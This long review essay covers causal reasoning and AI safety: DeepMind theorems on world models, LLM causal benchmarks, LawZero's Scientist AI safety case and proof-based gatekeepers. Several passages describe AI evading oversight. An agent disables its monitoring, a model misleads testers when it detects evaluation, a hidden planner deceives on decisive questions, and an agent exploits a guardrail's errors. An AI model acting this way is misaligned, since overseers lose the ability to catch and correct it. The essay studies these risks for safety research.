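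Kostin and colleagues worked out when this saves data, for models that add up weighted features. To get within an error ε of the best model, a learner that starts afresh in the new population needs roughly in proportion to *d*/ε patients, where *d* is the number of features. In favourable cases, a learner with causal knowledge needs patients in proportion only to *d*. With 50 features and an ε of 0.01, the first learner needs about 5,000 patients and the second about 50, ignoring constant factors. This saving requires plenty of data from the old population and a shortlist that contains a good model. The other models on the shortlist must also be clearly worse, because no algorithm can reliably choose between nearly equal models from a few patients. Large shifts tend to widen these differences, so causal knowledge is most useful when conditions change a lot.

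Nastl and Hardt suggest that causal methods may still prove useful in two medical settings. One is predicting which pneumonia patients would die outside hospital, where the misleading asthma pattern would matter. The other is predicting deaths after a hospital changes its computer system, which can change how staff record information without changing anyone's health. The November 2026 hospital study found a related problem in a model that seemed to predict injuries but was mostly detecting which measurements were missing from the records. The model would probably fail in a hospital that recorded the same measurements for everyone.

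Most of these benchmarks test prediction, where the model's answers don't change what it is predicting. An AI agent's actions change the conditions it faces, as happened when the driving network took over the brakes. That makes mistakes about cause and effect more dangerous, but also gives the agent a way to correct them. If the network had learned by driving in a simulator instead of copying recordings, waiting for the brake light before braking would have made it crash, and training would have discouraged the habit.

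## Do systems trained by trial and error learn causes anyway, and does that make them safe?

A driverless car that learns by driving has to get some causes right to avoid crashing. If the same is true of more general systems, trial and error might give AI the causal knowledge that supporters of claim A want, without anyone writing it down. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved that sufficiently capable agents must have a good deal of this knowledge. But an agent can use it to pursue any aim, so having it doesn't make an agent safe.

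### Why an adaptable agent must know causes

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) considered an agent that makes a decision and gets a result that depends partly on the state of the world. The agent's *regret* is how much worse it does, on average, than the best possible policy would. They imagined changing the world in many ways and telling the agent what changed each time. Each change was an intervention on one or more variables, or a lottery between several interventions.

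They proved that if an agent has no regret under any of these changes, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects the result, including variables the agent never observes. If the agent has a little regret, its decisions are enough to reconstruct an approximate model, which may leave out weak causal links.

For example, suppose an AI system can either evacuate a riverside town or do nothing. Evacuating loses 10 points. Doing nothing loses 100 points if the town floods and none if it doesn't. A tester wants to know what probability the system assigns to a flood if the dam upstream releases water, but can observe only its actions.

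The tester announces a lottery. With probability *q* the dam will release water, and otherwise a barrier will keep the river out of the town. If *p* is the chance that a release floods the town, doing nothing costs 100 × *p* × *q* points on average, and the system should evacuate when this is more than 10. The tester gradually raises *q* and sees the system switch to evacuation at 25%. At that point the two options cost the same, so

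100 × *p* × 0.25 = 10, which gives *p* = 0.4.

The system therefore acts as if a release has a 40% chance of flooding the town. The tester can use a similar lottery to find the risk implied by the system's choices when the dam stays shut. If that risk is 5%, the system is acting as if releases cause floods.

A system that had learned only correlations would do badly on this test. Operators usually release water during storms, so old records might show floods after 80% of releases, even though a release ordered by the tester would cause one only 40% of the time. A system that relied on the records would start to evacuate when *q* reached 12.5%. At that point, doing nothing would lose 5 points on average, 5 fewer than evacuating. If a system's regret never exceeds 1 point, it must switch when *q* is between 22.5% and 27.5%, so the tester will infer a risk between about 36% and 44%.

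The general proof works backwards from the result, using the causal links it has already recovered to find the ones before them. It assumes nothing about how the agent was built or trained. But it requires the best decision to depend on the state of the world, and it fails in a few finely balanced worlds where effects cancel out. It also covers only decisions that don't alter the world in ways that affect the result, such as an evacuation, which has no effect on the river. Richens and Everitt expected the theorem to extend to other decisions, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper whose title indicates such an extension.

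The theorem does not guarantee that training will produce an agent this adaptable. If several causal models fit the training data, as they did with the hospital records, no method can produce such an agent from those data without further assumptions. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. To make good decisions there from the start, the doctor must already know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases affect symptoms. A medical AI would need the same knowledge beforehand.

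### Agents that plan ahead

Most AI agents change the world they act in. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that pursue goals with several steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. It assumes that the agent can see the full state of its environment, that the environment's rules don't change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other.

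Suppose a robot presses a button that opens a door 70% of the time. A tester asks it to choose between two goals for its next 100 presses, having the door open at most *r* times or having it open more than *r* times. When *r* is low, the robot should choose "more than *r*". As the tester raises *r*, a good agent will switch to "at most *r*" at about 70, so the tester can infer how often it expects the button to work. The proof uses choices like this to recover the probability of every result of every action.

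The recovered probabilities become more accurate as the agent gets better at longer tasks. If the true probability is *P*, the error is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here *n* is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. If an event has a 50% chance of happening and the agent's failure rate is 10%, the error is at most about 11 percentage points with 51 steps and about 5 with 201. Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if its tasks are long enough.

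Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the world's rules with low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment.

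The theorem does not apply to agents that look only one step ahead. A robot whose only goal is to open the door with its next press needs to know which button is more likely to work, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if it always chooses correctly. The flood system also looks only one step ahead, but the tester keeps changing the odds, so a good system has to know the probabilities. Agents that pursue long tasks do have to know how the world works, and they also cause the most concern about reward hacking and loss of control.

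The 2025 theorem requires an agent to know less than a full causal model contains. Suppose an alarm and a light both come on whenever the robot presses a certain button. The robot can predict this and plan around it without knowing whether the alarm triggers the light. It would need to know that only if someone disconnected the alarm. An agent could also do well on long tasks without knowing about rare disasters. Under the theorem's formula, an agent that handles 201-step goals with a failure rate of 10% could still treat an event that happens once in a thousand presses as impossible.

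Both theorems use "learn" and "contain" in a broad sense. They show that someone could work out a model from the agent's choices, but not that the agent consults a model when it decides. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the meaning of "world model" surprisingly ambiguous and says that people can view even a policy for choosing actions as containing one.

### Accurate orbits without gravity

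A system can also make excellent predictions without learning the causes behind them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the positions of planets it had never seen, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Newton's law of gravitation explains these orbits with one formula, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to

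*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them.

To test whether the network had learned anything like this law, Vafa and colleagues gave it a little training on a new task, predicting forces, using 1% of the true forces on the planets in our solar system. A physicist could use Newton's law to calculate the rest from a few measurements, but the network's predictions for the remaining 99% were poor.

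They then trained it to predict forces in thousands of simulated solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers. They did this for five samples and got five different nonsensical formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include distance. When they gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law from its answers every time.

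Tests with the board game Othello suggest why. Networks trained to predict the next move almost always predicted legal ones. When Vafa and colleagues trained such a network to reconstruct the board, it made mistakes, but the wrong boards often allowed exactly the same moves as the right ones. The network had learned as much about the board as it needed to predict legal moves.

In a follow-up study, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) show that the result for orbits depended on the network's setup. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. The network then learned the shape of each planet's ellipse when given the last 100 positions, and represented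 the gravitational force almost perfectly when given only the last two.

The network with the longer memory predicted orbits more accurately, so training for accuracy alone would have favoured ellipses over forces. But an engineer would need the force law, not the ellipse, to work out what would happen if a rocket pushed the planet. Liu and colleagues got the force law by using their prior knowledge of physics that two recent positions are enough to determine the next one. They also knew which force to look for inside the network. Researchers studying an unknown system would have neither piece of knowledge.

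The orbit experiments are consistent with the DeepMind theorems. The original network learned to make one kind of prediction in a world where nobody intervened, so it could do its task without learning what an intervention would change. Together, the results suggest that a system trained by trial and error learns the causes it needs for its training tasks, and learns more when those tasks and conditions vary widely. This makes it hard to know what a particular system has learned.

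### What language models know about causes

Language models learn from text that already describes millions of causes and effects. Zečević, Willig and colleagues argued in *Causal Parrots* (2023) that such models "cannot be causal" and merely repeat the causal facts in their training data. That was a reasonable suspicion about the models of 2023. Today's models can run experiments and analyse the results, so researchers can test whether they discover causes they could not have learned from text.

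Older tests have become hard to interpret. CLadder, a program released in 2023, generates yes-or-no questions about causes, and recent reasoning models regularly get more than 90% of them right. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), Clarke, Karn and colleagues found that many of the questions can be answered with a shortcut. For example, some give several probabilities and ask whether an action would make an outcome more likely, but comparing the first two almost always gives the right answer. A simple statistical program that used only superficial features of the questions scored 87%.

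Clarke and colleagues also deleted the description of what causes what, which makes the questions impossible to answer by formal causal reasoning, yet the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that the models had trained on published CLadder questions and learned the shortcuts. High scores on CLadder are therefore weak evidence of causal reasoning, though they don't show that the models lack it. *METER* (2026), another benchmark, found that language models were easily distracted by irrelevant details and often gave answers that did not fit the text they were given.

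A better test is to give a model an unfamiliar system and let it experiment. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) did this with simulated greenhouses, data centres and hospital wards in which something had gone wrong. An AI agent had 15 experiments to find the problem among about 25 controls. The controls had realistic names, but the researchers assigned their causal roles at random, so the agent could not rely on what it had read. To pass, it had to recommend a repair that achieved at least 90% of the best possible improvement and explain the cause correctly.

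GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, did best of the 12 models tested and passed 43% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 17% of the time, and none of the openly available models reached 4%. In separate tasks, where the researchers told the models which causal question to answer, nine of 17 models got at least 96% right in their best set-up. So the strongest models can usually answer a causal question they are given, but they are much less reliable at working out what to test.

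GPT-6 Astra found a working repair in 53% of cases. A short scripted procedure, which ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tested them, found one in 51%. The model tested the right controls in the right direction in about 90% of cases, and when it failed it had usually missed the right dose or a second control, so the similar scores don't mean that it was just following correlations. It also had some trouble keeping track of the evidence, since its pass rate rose from 41% to 56% when the researchers let it see its full history instead of only its latest result and its own notes. But no model repaired more than 6% of the systems that had two independent causes.

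Across all the models, only 55% of the agents' working repairs came with a correct explanation, so an engineer who judged the agents by their repairs alone would overestimate how well they understood the systems. The agents' regret is also well above the low level that the DeepMind theorems assume, so we can't use the theorems to determine how complete their causal knowledge is. Still, the best agents clearly do more than repeat memorized facts, and developers have strong commercial reasons to improve their causal reasoning.

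### The same knowledge can serve any aim

Richens and Everitt also proved the converse of their main result. An agent with an accurate causal model can work out the best policy for any objective that depends on the variables in the model, without further data. They suggest this could explain how AI trained on narrow tasks becomes competent at many others. The proof also means that having an accurate causal model doesn't limit what the agent tries to achieve.

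Suppose the flood system's goal were instead to cause as much damage as possible. It would do nothing whenever that would cause more damage than evacuating, and evacuate otherwise. Its choice would still switch when *q* reached 25%, but in the opposite direction, and the tester would again infer that a release has a 40% chance of flooding the town. This system and the original have the same knowledge of the river but opposite goals. Philosophers who write about AI use the term *orthogonality thesis* for the general idea that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal.

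Nothing in a causal model makes an agent see what is right and want to do it, though an agent that understood the world well enough might. A doctor and a poisoner can agree about what a large dose of a drug will do and still want different outcomes.

Better causal knowledge can make an agent with a harmful goal more dangerous. Suppose a system tries to disable its own monitoring, and each attempt has a 10% chance of working. It will fail nine times on average before it succeeds, which gives people nine chances to notice. If it understands the monitoring well enough to succeed 90% of the time, it will probably succeed on the first attempt. Developers who rely on small failures for warning, as airlines rely on near misses, would get far fewer warnings.

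If capable agents will learn causes anyway, supporters of claim A can't argue that reasoning from causes would make AI safe. They need to show that safety depends on how the AI represents that knowledge, or on what it is trying to do.

### Can people read it?

Their best reply is that people can read and correct an explicit model. If the flood system stores the 40% as a number, an engineer can see that it dates from before the town raised its riverbank, and change it. If a network's weights encode the same estimate, the engineer may not know that it exists. Retraining might correct it, but could also change other things unintentionally.

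Richens and colleagues' theorem shows that a capable agent's choices reveal a model of the world. They think people could extract that model and use it to check the agent's plans. The extracted model would become more accurate as the agent became more capable. If this worked at scale, developers could get many of the benefits of explicit structure from systems that learn by trial and error.

But their method takes the agent's goal as given, and a potentially dangerous agent's goal is in doubt. Suppose the flood system secretly assigns evacuation a penalty of 20 points instead of 10. It will then switch when *q* reaches 50%, and the tester will conclude that a release has only a 20% chance of flooding the town. The tester can't tell from this one test whether the system has a false belief about the river or a different goal.

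In this simple case, the tester could find out how much weight the system really gives to avoiding evacuation by using another lottery, in which the town certainly floods if the dam releases water. That would work only if the system behaved the same way in tests as in practice. Models can often detect when they are being evaluated, so a capable system might give misleading answers if it had a reason to. Researchers are also trying to read what systems have learned directly from inside their networks, which would not depend on the system's choices.

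An explicit model doesn't remove this problem if the system also has large learned parts, because those parts could contain further knowledge that nobody can read. The DeepMind results suggest a way to check for it. If a system copes with changes better than its explicit model should allow, it must be using information that isn't in the model.

Causal knowledge can also make AI safer by preventing mistakes, such as denying asthmatic patients intensive care or evacuating a town needlessly. For a narrow system that makes decisions like these, people can state the aim and check that the system follows it, so better causal knowledge should mostly reduce harm. For a general agent whose aims come from training, the same knowledge could prevent many small accidents but also make a deliberate attempt to escape control more likely to succeed.

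## Can an AI be trained to explain and predict without pursuing goals?

If accurate causal knowledge can serve any aim, one way to make an AI safer is to give it that knowledge but no aims. Newton's laws can be used to predict where a rocket will land, but they contain no goal about where it should land. Bengio thinks a machine could likewise predict floods, illnesses and human behaviour without preferring any outcome.

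In February 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system with one part that generates theories to explain data and another that uses them to answer questions. They wanted it to help researchers, check the actions of AI agents, and help people build more capable AI safely. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal a few months later, is now trying to build it. LawZero presented its mathematical case for the design's safety in July 2026 in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026).

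The design's central component, the Predictor, should reason from causal models, which is claim A. The safety case is an attempt at claim B, because its aim is to predict from the training method what kind of system will result.

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) divides agency into three parts: intelligence, the range of actions open to a system, and goal-directedness, which means favouring some outcomes over others. LawZero wants a very intelligent system with few actions open to it and almost no goal-directedness.

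### Separating what people say from what is true

Language models may pick up the goals of the people whose text they learn from. LawZero therefore plans to use *contextualisation*, which rewrites most sources in the training data as records of who said what. "The Earth is flat" becomes a record that this claim was published on a society's website in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false. Only direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proved statements count as plain facts.

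Whenever someone claims X, the system must also consider a separate, unobserved statement, "X is true", and estimate its probability. Suppose half of all old dams of a certain type have a hidden crack. Owners say their dam is sound 98% of the time when it is, and 90% of the time when it is cracked. A model that imitated owners would call a dam sound 94% of the time. But the probability that a dam is sound, given that its owner says so, is

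0.5 × 0.98 / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 52%.

The owner's word provides almost no evidence, because owners say nearly the same thing whether the dam is sound or cracked. If a sensor then measures heavy seepage, which occurs in 5% of sound dams and 60% of cracked ones, the probability that the dam is sound falls to about 8%.

That figure should hardly change if a thousand websites copy the owner's statement. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. A language model trained on it would tend to repeat those claims, while the Predictor should only learn more about the people who make them.

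Bengio and colleagues state what contextualisation has to achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm for it. Someone also has to decide which scientific statements count as plain facts. Their paper treats "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, but scientific theories in general as claims people have made. If the software systematically mislabelled claims as facts, the Predictor would learn those claims as facts.

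They also assume that the Predictor will interpret "X is true" as a statement about the world, even in subjects where its data consists almost entirely of claims. They reason that one fact, such as a drug's real effect, can explain thousands of statements by different people in different languages, which is simpler than explaining each statement separately. They present this as a premise for experiments to test.

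### Training towards the posterior

The 52% for the dam is a *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that results from updating a starting set of beliefs on the evidence. The Predictor is a neural network that takes a statement and some context and outputs a probability, which training moves towards the posterior. The starting beliefs cover an enormous range of causal models, each a program that gives the causes of every variable. Shorter programs start with more weight, and models gain weight if they explain the data well.

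In the hospital example, two causal models fitted the same records but gave different death rates for asthmatic patients kept on the ward, 20% and 7.4%. If the models were weighted equally, the posterior probability of death would be 13.7%, and a doctor who asked for the reasons could learn that two explanations were still possible. A trial could settle which explanation was right, but more computing would not.

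Nobody can compute the exact posterior over so many models, so the Predictor has to approximate it, and a neural network may learn too slowly to do so accurately. Developers can't speed up training by starting from an existing language model, because the safety case covers only a network trained entirely on contextualised data. Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor becomes accurate in the limit of unlimited data and computing, but they leave estimating its error with finite resources to future work.

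Bengio and colleagues suggest that the system should meanwhile allow wide margins for error and decline to answer when it is very uncertain. This would prevent some mistakes, but a system that learned slowly might decline too often to be of much use. It could also be confidently wrong on unusual questions. Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to become rarer with training but not to disappear.

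### Explanations that have to support the answer

People can't check much about a single probability. So a component called the Explainer proposes statements that might account for an answer, the Predictor assigns a probability to each, and the system combines them. For the question of whether a dam will overflow tonight, the Explainer might propose that a storm is coming. Suppose the Predictor gives the storm a 30% chance, and gives an overflow a 50% chance with the storm and 1% without it. The combined answer is

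0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 15.7%.

An immediate answer of 2% would have conflicted with the Predictor's own reasoning, and training penalises such conflicts. This gives the Predictor's reasoning an advantage over the after-the-fact explanations that Rudin criticised.

The Explainer doesn't have to be trustworthy. Fornasiere and colleagues compare it to the prover in a mathematical proof system, where a powerful but untrusted program suggests arguments and a more limited, trusted one checks them. A misleading explanation should do little harm if the Predictor assigns low probabilities to the explanation's steps.

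But the network might detect a faint sign that a dam is about to fail and still give an answer that doesn't reflect it. AI safety researchers call the general problem of getting a model to reveal such information *eliciting latent knowledge*. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor uses the same language for observed and inferred facts, so people can ask it whether something is true instead of what an expert would say about it.

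They accept that this is only a partial solution, because the network could hold beliefs that can't be put into sentences. They argue that the design can still be safe, since causing serious harm on purpose would take a pattern of false reassurances. That is a reasonable answer to the fear of deception, but it is less reassuring about the dam, which could fail because of one thing the network had detected but not reported.

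### Why the design rules out learning from outcomes

Suppose an AI publishes a forecast of whether a bank will fail this month. If it forecasts a 20% chance, customers stay calm and the bank fails 20% of the time. If it forecasts 99%, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails 99% of the time. Either forecast is correct, in that it matches the failure rate it leads to. But the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, a standard measure of error, is 0.16 for the 20% forecast and 0.0099 for the 99% forecast. If developers rewarded the AI for low error once the outcome was known, it would learn by trial and error to publish the 99% forecast, which causes a bank run.

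LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* makes the same point with a footballer who predicts that his team will lose the World Cup and then plays badly on purpose.

A training process has *consequence invariance* if it never selects a system for the real-world effects of its outputs. The Predictor would learn from a fixed set of past records, and its score would depend only on how closely its probabilities matched the posterior for those records. Developers would also have to avoid selecting for real-world effects when choosing between versions of the network. If they kept the version whose forecasts proved most accurate after release, they could favor one whose forecasts caused the bank runs it predicted, even without explicitly rewarding it for doing so.

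Reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes works by this kind of selection, so the design excludes it even when people want the outcomes. It also excludes training on human approval, because approval is an effect of the answer. Developers can't solve the problem by switching off the rewards after training because, as Bengio points out, a system trained this way keeps behaving as if rewards were still coming.

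The Predictor can still learn to predict consequences. Developers can ask how likely the bank is to fail if the system announces 20%, treating the announcement as an intervention, do(forecast = 20%). Both 20% and 99% would still be accurate if announced. A separate program, not the Predictor, chooses which forecast to publish. People can read this program and have approved the rule it follows, such as preferring the forecast that would do less harm. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to these hypothetical questions remains an open problem.

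Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition of consequence invariance. Roughly, if two futures are equally likely beforehand, swapping them must make no difference to the training. A predictor can have the same symmetry. For example, suppose a marker moves left or right along a line at random, and forecasts can nudge it either way. A symmetrical predictor could not steer the marker from both directions to a point five steps right of centre, because any pull towards that point would come with an equal pull towards its mirror image on the left. But it could hold the marker at the centre, so the definition doesn't exclude all steering. Bengio and colleagues also concede that the property is hard to confirm by watching how a system behaves.

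The rule applies to one training run at a time. The data for the next run may include records of what happened after a forecast, treated as ordinary history. If a company did many runs and kept the design that pleased its customers most, the company itself would be selecting designs for their consequences.

### Withholding risky answers

An honest answer can still be dangerous. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would. Before releasing that number, the system uses the Predictor to estimate how likely a harm listed by its designers would be if it released the answer and if it withheld it. In the example, releasing the answer has a 30% chance of causing such a harm, so the system withholds it.

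The Predictor acts here as a *guardrail*. It estimates the probability of harm, whereas some other designs try to prove that a system is safe. The exact rule is that the system withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the logarithm of the odds of harm by a set amount or more. The odds are the chance that the harm happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

Many small risks can each pass such a test and still add up. Suppose the limit allows any answer that raises the odds of harm by 1%. If a thousand answers each raised the odds by that much and their effects accumulated, they would multiply the odds by 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. The safety case must therefore also assume that the series of answers would stay within an overall limit if the Predictor matched the posterior exactly. Bengio and colleagues say that developers must check or assume this for each use.

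They also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. In a hospital, that might delay treatment, and a guardrail that blocked a dam controller would need a safe action to fall back on.

The guardrail could check another AI's actions in the same way. This will be Scientist AI's first use, on models such as Claude and Gemini, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. But if developers rewarded an agent for getting its actions approved, the agent could learn to exploit the guardrail's mistakes, just as models learned to cheat in ways that a weak monitor missed.

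### Can it do science without acting?

Scientists learn by running experiments, which requires taking action. Bengio and colleagues argued in their 2025 proposal that people can use a system's predictions to design experiments without training an agent to carry them out.

In the hospital example, a simple program could compare possible experiments by how much the two causal models' predictions differ. A trial that randomly assigned asthmatic patients to the ward would clearly distinguish between the models, but doctors would probably reject it as unethical.

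A laboratory that ran thousands of experiments a day would need software to choose and carry them out. In the 2026 design, the separate, readable program makes these decisions and the Predictor checks them. The system may also use tools such as databases and simulations, but only to improve its answer to the current question.

The system still needs to be able to choose experiments, and even the strongest models in Chen and colleagues' tests were unreliable at this. If the Predictor has the same weakness, the Explainer or the surrounding program will have to provide much of the scientific ability. As the system relies more on those parts, the safety case covers less of it.

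### A bound on dangerous Predictors

If training succeeded completely, the Predictor would match the posterior, and it would be safe as long as the assumption about the overall limit held. Real training always stops earlier, so the central theorem is about imperfect Predictors. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of some chosen harm by more than a set limit. The harm might be that the system escapes human oversight, for example by copying itself to an outside computer. They then sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands according to their total error, and define two quantities:

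- **R_shell** is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random.
- **C_bad** is the most that training multiplies the dangerous fraction within any band.

The theorem is

P(training yields a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The proof is short. Before training, the dangerous fraction of each band is at most R_shell. Training multiplies that fraction by at most C_bad, so afterwards it is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it is also at most C_bad × R_shell.

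Suppose R_shell is one in a billion. The bound then depends on C_bad:

| C_bad | Highest possible chance of a dangerous Predictor |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | One in a million |
| 100 million | One in ten |
| 1 billion | 100%, so the theorem gives no protection |

The proof doesn't use consequence invariance. Much the same inequality would hold for a system trained by reinforcement learning, although C_bad might be enormous. The case for safety therefore depends on arguing that both numbers are small, and nobody can calculate either directly.

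Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. They imagine a Predictor that acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users, it might have to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of them. If one Predictor in a hundred made any particular one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all 10,000 would be

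0.01¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But errors in a neural network are unlikely to be independent, because the network uses the same weights for every answer. Safety assessors made a similar mistake when they treated failures of Fukushima's backup generators as independent. If one Predictor in a million generally underestimated the harm that chatbots do, that flaw alone could produce all 10,000 errors, and R_shell would be at least one in a million. The paper's appendix acknowledges that dangerous errors can be much less rare than expected if they fall where the network can vary a lot without losing accuracy.

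Researchers can't settle the question by testing random networks either. Almost none would be as accurate as a trained Predictor, so the tests would provide very little evidence about the bands that matter most.

### Could a hidden optimiser form?

C_bad is small if training doesn't favour dangerous Predictors over equally accurate harmless ones. Consequence invariance is the main reason to expect this, because training doesn't reward a Predictor for what happens after it answers. But training could favour dangerous Predictors by accident. A network might develop an internal process that plans towards a goal, because planning helps it predict chess players, companies or computer programs. It might then use its answers to pursue a goal of its own.

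Suppose one in a million random Predictors contains such a planner, one in a thousand planners is dangerous, and Predictors without planners are all harmless. Then one Predictor in a billion is dangerous before training. If planning is such an easy way to become accurate that nearly every trained Predictor contains a planner, about one in a thousand is dangerous after training. C_bad is then about a million, even though the training never rewarded harm.

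Bengio and colleagues reply that a dangerous planner would have to either reveal itself in the explanations or keep giving false reassurances, which would increase its error. They require safety questions to make up a meaningful share of training so that such errors count. This should work against a planner that often misleads people, but one that misled them on only a few decisive questions would add very little to its total error. They accept that errors in a few places can fit within a band, but argue that only a small fraction of such errors would combine to support a harmful plan.

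A planner would be even harder to catch if it could tell when it was in training. Researchers at LawZero found a possible way for a model to do this. When they disturbed the internal signals of ordinary language models as the models processed one sentence, the models could easily identify which sentence it was. With a few examples, the models could also learn to distinguish two kinds of disturbance. Developers have used one kind in training and sometimes use the other when running a model, so a model might treat the disturbances as clues to whether it is in training.

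The claim that training won't concentrate on dangerous Predictors is therefore plausible but unproved. Bengio and colleagues suggest trying to refute it by training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar total error. Finding many would show that the assumed numbers were too low, but finding none would be much weaker evidence for the claim. If researchers trained 1,000 Predictors and all were harmless, the true rate of dangerous ones could still be as high as 0.3%.

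The paper also has a simpler result that doesn't depend on C_bad being small. With enough computing, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and its risk approaches the posterior's. But this gives no assurance about a Predictor whose training stopped at any particular point.

### Outside the safety case

The theorem measures danger by what the posterior predicts, and the posterior can be wrong. If nothing in the data suggested that a landslide could make a dam overflow, the posterior would underestimate the risk, and a Predictor that made the same error would still count as safe. Bengio and colleagues exclude errors like this, whether from too little data or too little computation. They also exclude deliberate misuse, data rigged to produce a harmful posterior, and the effects of several Predictors interacting.

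To limit misuse, Fornasiere and colleagues would let the public ask only factual questions, not questions about how a person or other agent would behave. Otherwise, someone might ask what an expert chemist would do to make an illegal drug. This restriction would also block many harmless questions about how people behave.

The most important omission is agents built on the Predictor, because turning it into an agent would take little work. A short program could use the Predictor to estimate how likely a town is to flood under each setting of a dam's gate, and then choose the setting with the lowest risk or, if someone changed one line, the highest.

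In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero acknowledges that its case doesn't establish the safety of such agents, and says it is now researching them. The design does have one advantage, because the goal would be in a program that people can read. An engineer could find the changed line, but might have no way to find a goal that a network learned from rewards.

### The evidence so far

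In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed the 2025 proposal, the non-technical overview and the experiments with disturbed language models, but no demonstration of the complete system. Be Giant reported that month that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

LawZero now has the means to run larger tests. It started with $40 million from philanthropists. In July 2026, LawZero announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the design's core components. In September, Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars, according to LawZero (2026).

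Researchers can test some of the assumptions before building the whole system. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving a Predictor pairs of otherwise identical questions, one about whether a statement is true and the other about whether someone made it. Its answers should also stay the same when researchers reword or translate a question, and it should detect contradictions.

They also suggest training an existing language model further on contextualised data with the new objective, then checking whether its safety and reasoning improve. Researchers could give a second copy of the same model the usual post-training and compare the two methods in systems of similar ability. This comparison could show whether the new training reduces flattery and false claims, but it would reveal little about C_bad, because a few training runs could easily miss a rare, dangerous Predictor.

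## Can an AI's actions be proved safe against a model of the world?

Scientist AI's guardrail would estimate how likely an action is to cause harm. A stricter guardrail would require a mathematical proof that the action is safe and block any action without one. Such proofs are easy to write for a simple model of the world, but they protect people only as far as the model matches reality. Critics doubt that anyone will have a good enough model of the most serious dangers from AI in time.

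### A world model, a specification and a verifier

In the approach that Dalrymple and colleagues call "guaranteed safe AI", a verifier checks an AI, or one of its outputs, against a world model and a specification. The best result would be a formal proof that a computer can check, but they would also accept a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure.

Specifications and verifiers both vary in strength. One of the weakest specifications is a panel of people who judge whether the AI's behaviour seems safe. The strongest would encode everything humans might want in every situation. Most specifications engineers write today are far more limited, such as a rule that a drone must stay inside a certain area. Verifiers range from improvised tests to a proof short enough for a person to read. Even extensive ordinary testing is not a strong guarantee on this scale, because it does not quantify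 what the tests missed.

A *gatekeeper* would use these parts together. An AI proposes a plan and attaches a proof that the plan meets the specification. A simple program then checks every step of the proof. If the proof is valid, the plan goes ahead, and if not, a backup system takes over. Nobody has to trust or understand the AI, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for a checker.

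ARIA's original plan for Safeguarded AI was for AI to do much of the remaining work too. Advanced models would help experts write the world model and the specification, and search for proofs. Further training would turn a powerful model into a network that is easier to verify. Teams of people would audit the world model, since every proof would depend on it.

### A tank that cannot overflow

Suppose an AI controls the water in a tank that overflows above 100 litres. At each step the AI adds *u* litres, and a disturbance *d*, such as rain, adds up to 2 more. If the level is now *x*, the next level is

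*x′* = *x* + *u* + *d*, with *d* ≤ 2.

This equation is the world model, and the specification is that the level never exceeds 100. The gate allows *u* only if *x* + *u* ≤ 98. If it blocks *u*, a backup valve removes 2 litres, or empties the tank if less than 2 litres remain.

A proof by induction shows that the specification holds at the start, and that if it holds at one step it also holds at the next:

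- **Start:** the tank contains at most 100 litres.
- **If the gate approves:** *x* + *u* is at most 98, so the next level is at most 98 + 2 = 100.
- **If the gate refuses:** *x* is at most 100, so the valve brings it to 98 or less, and the disturbance brings it back to 100 at most.

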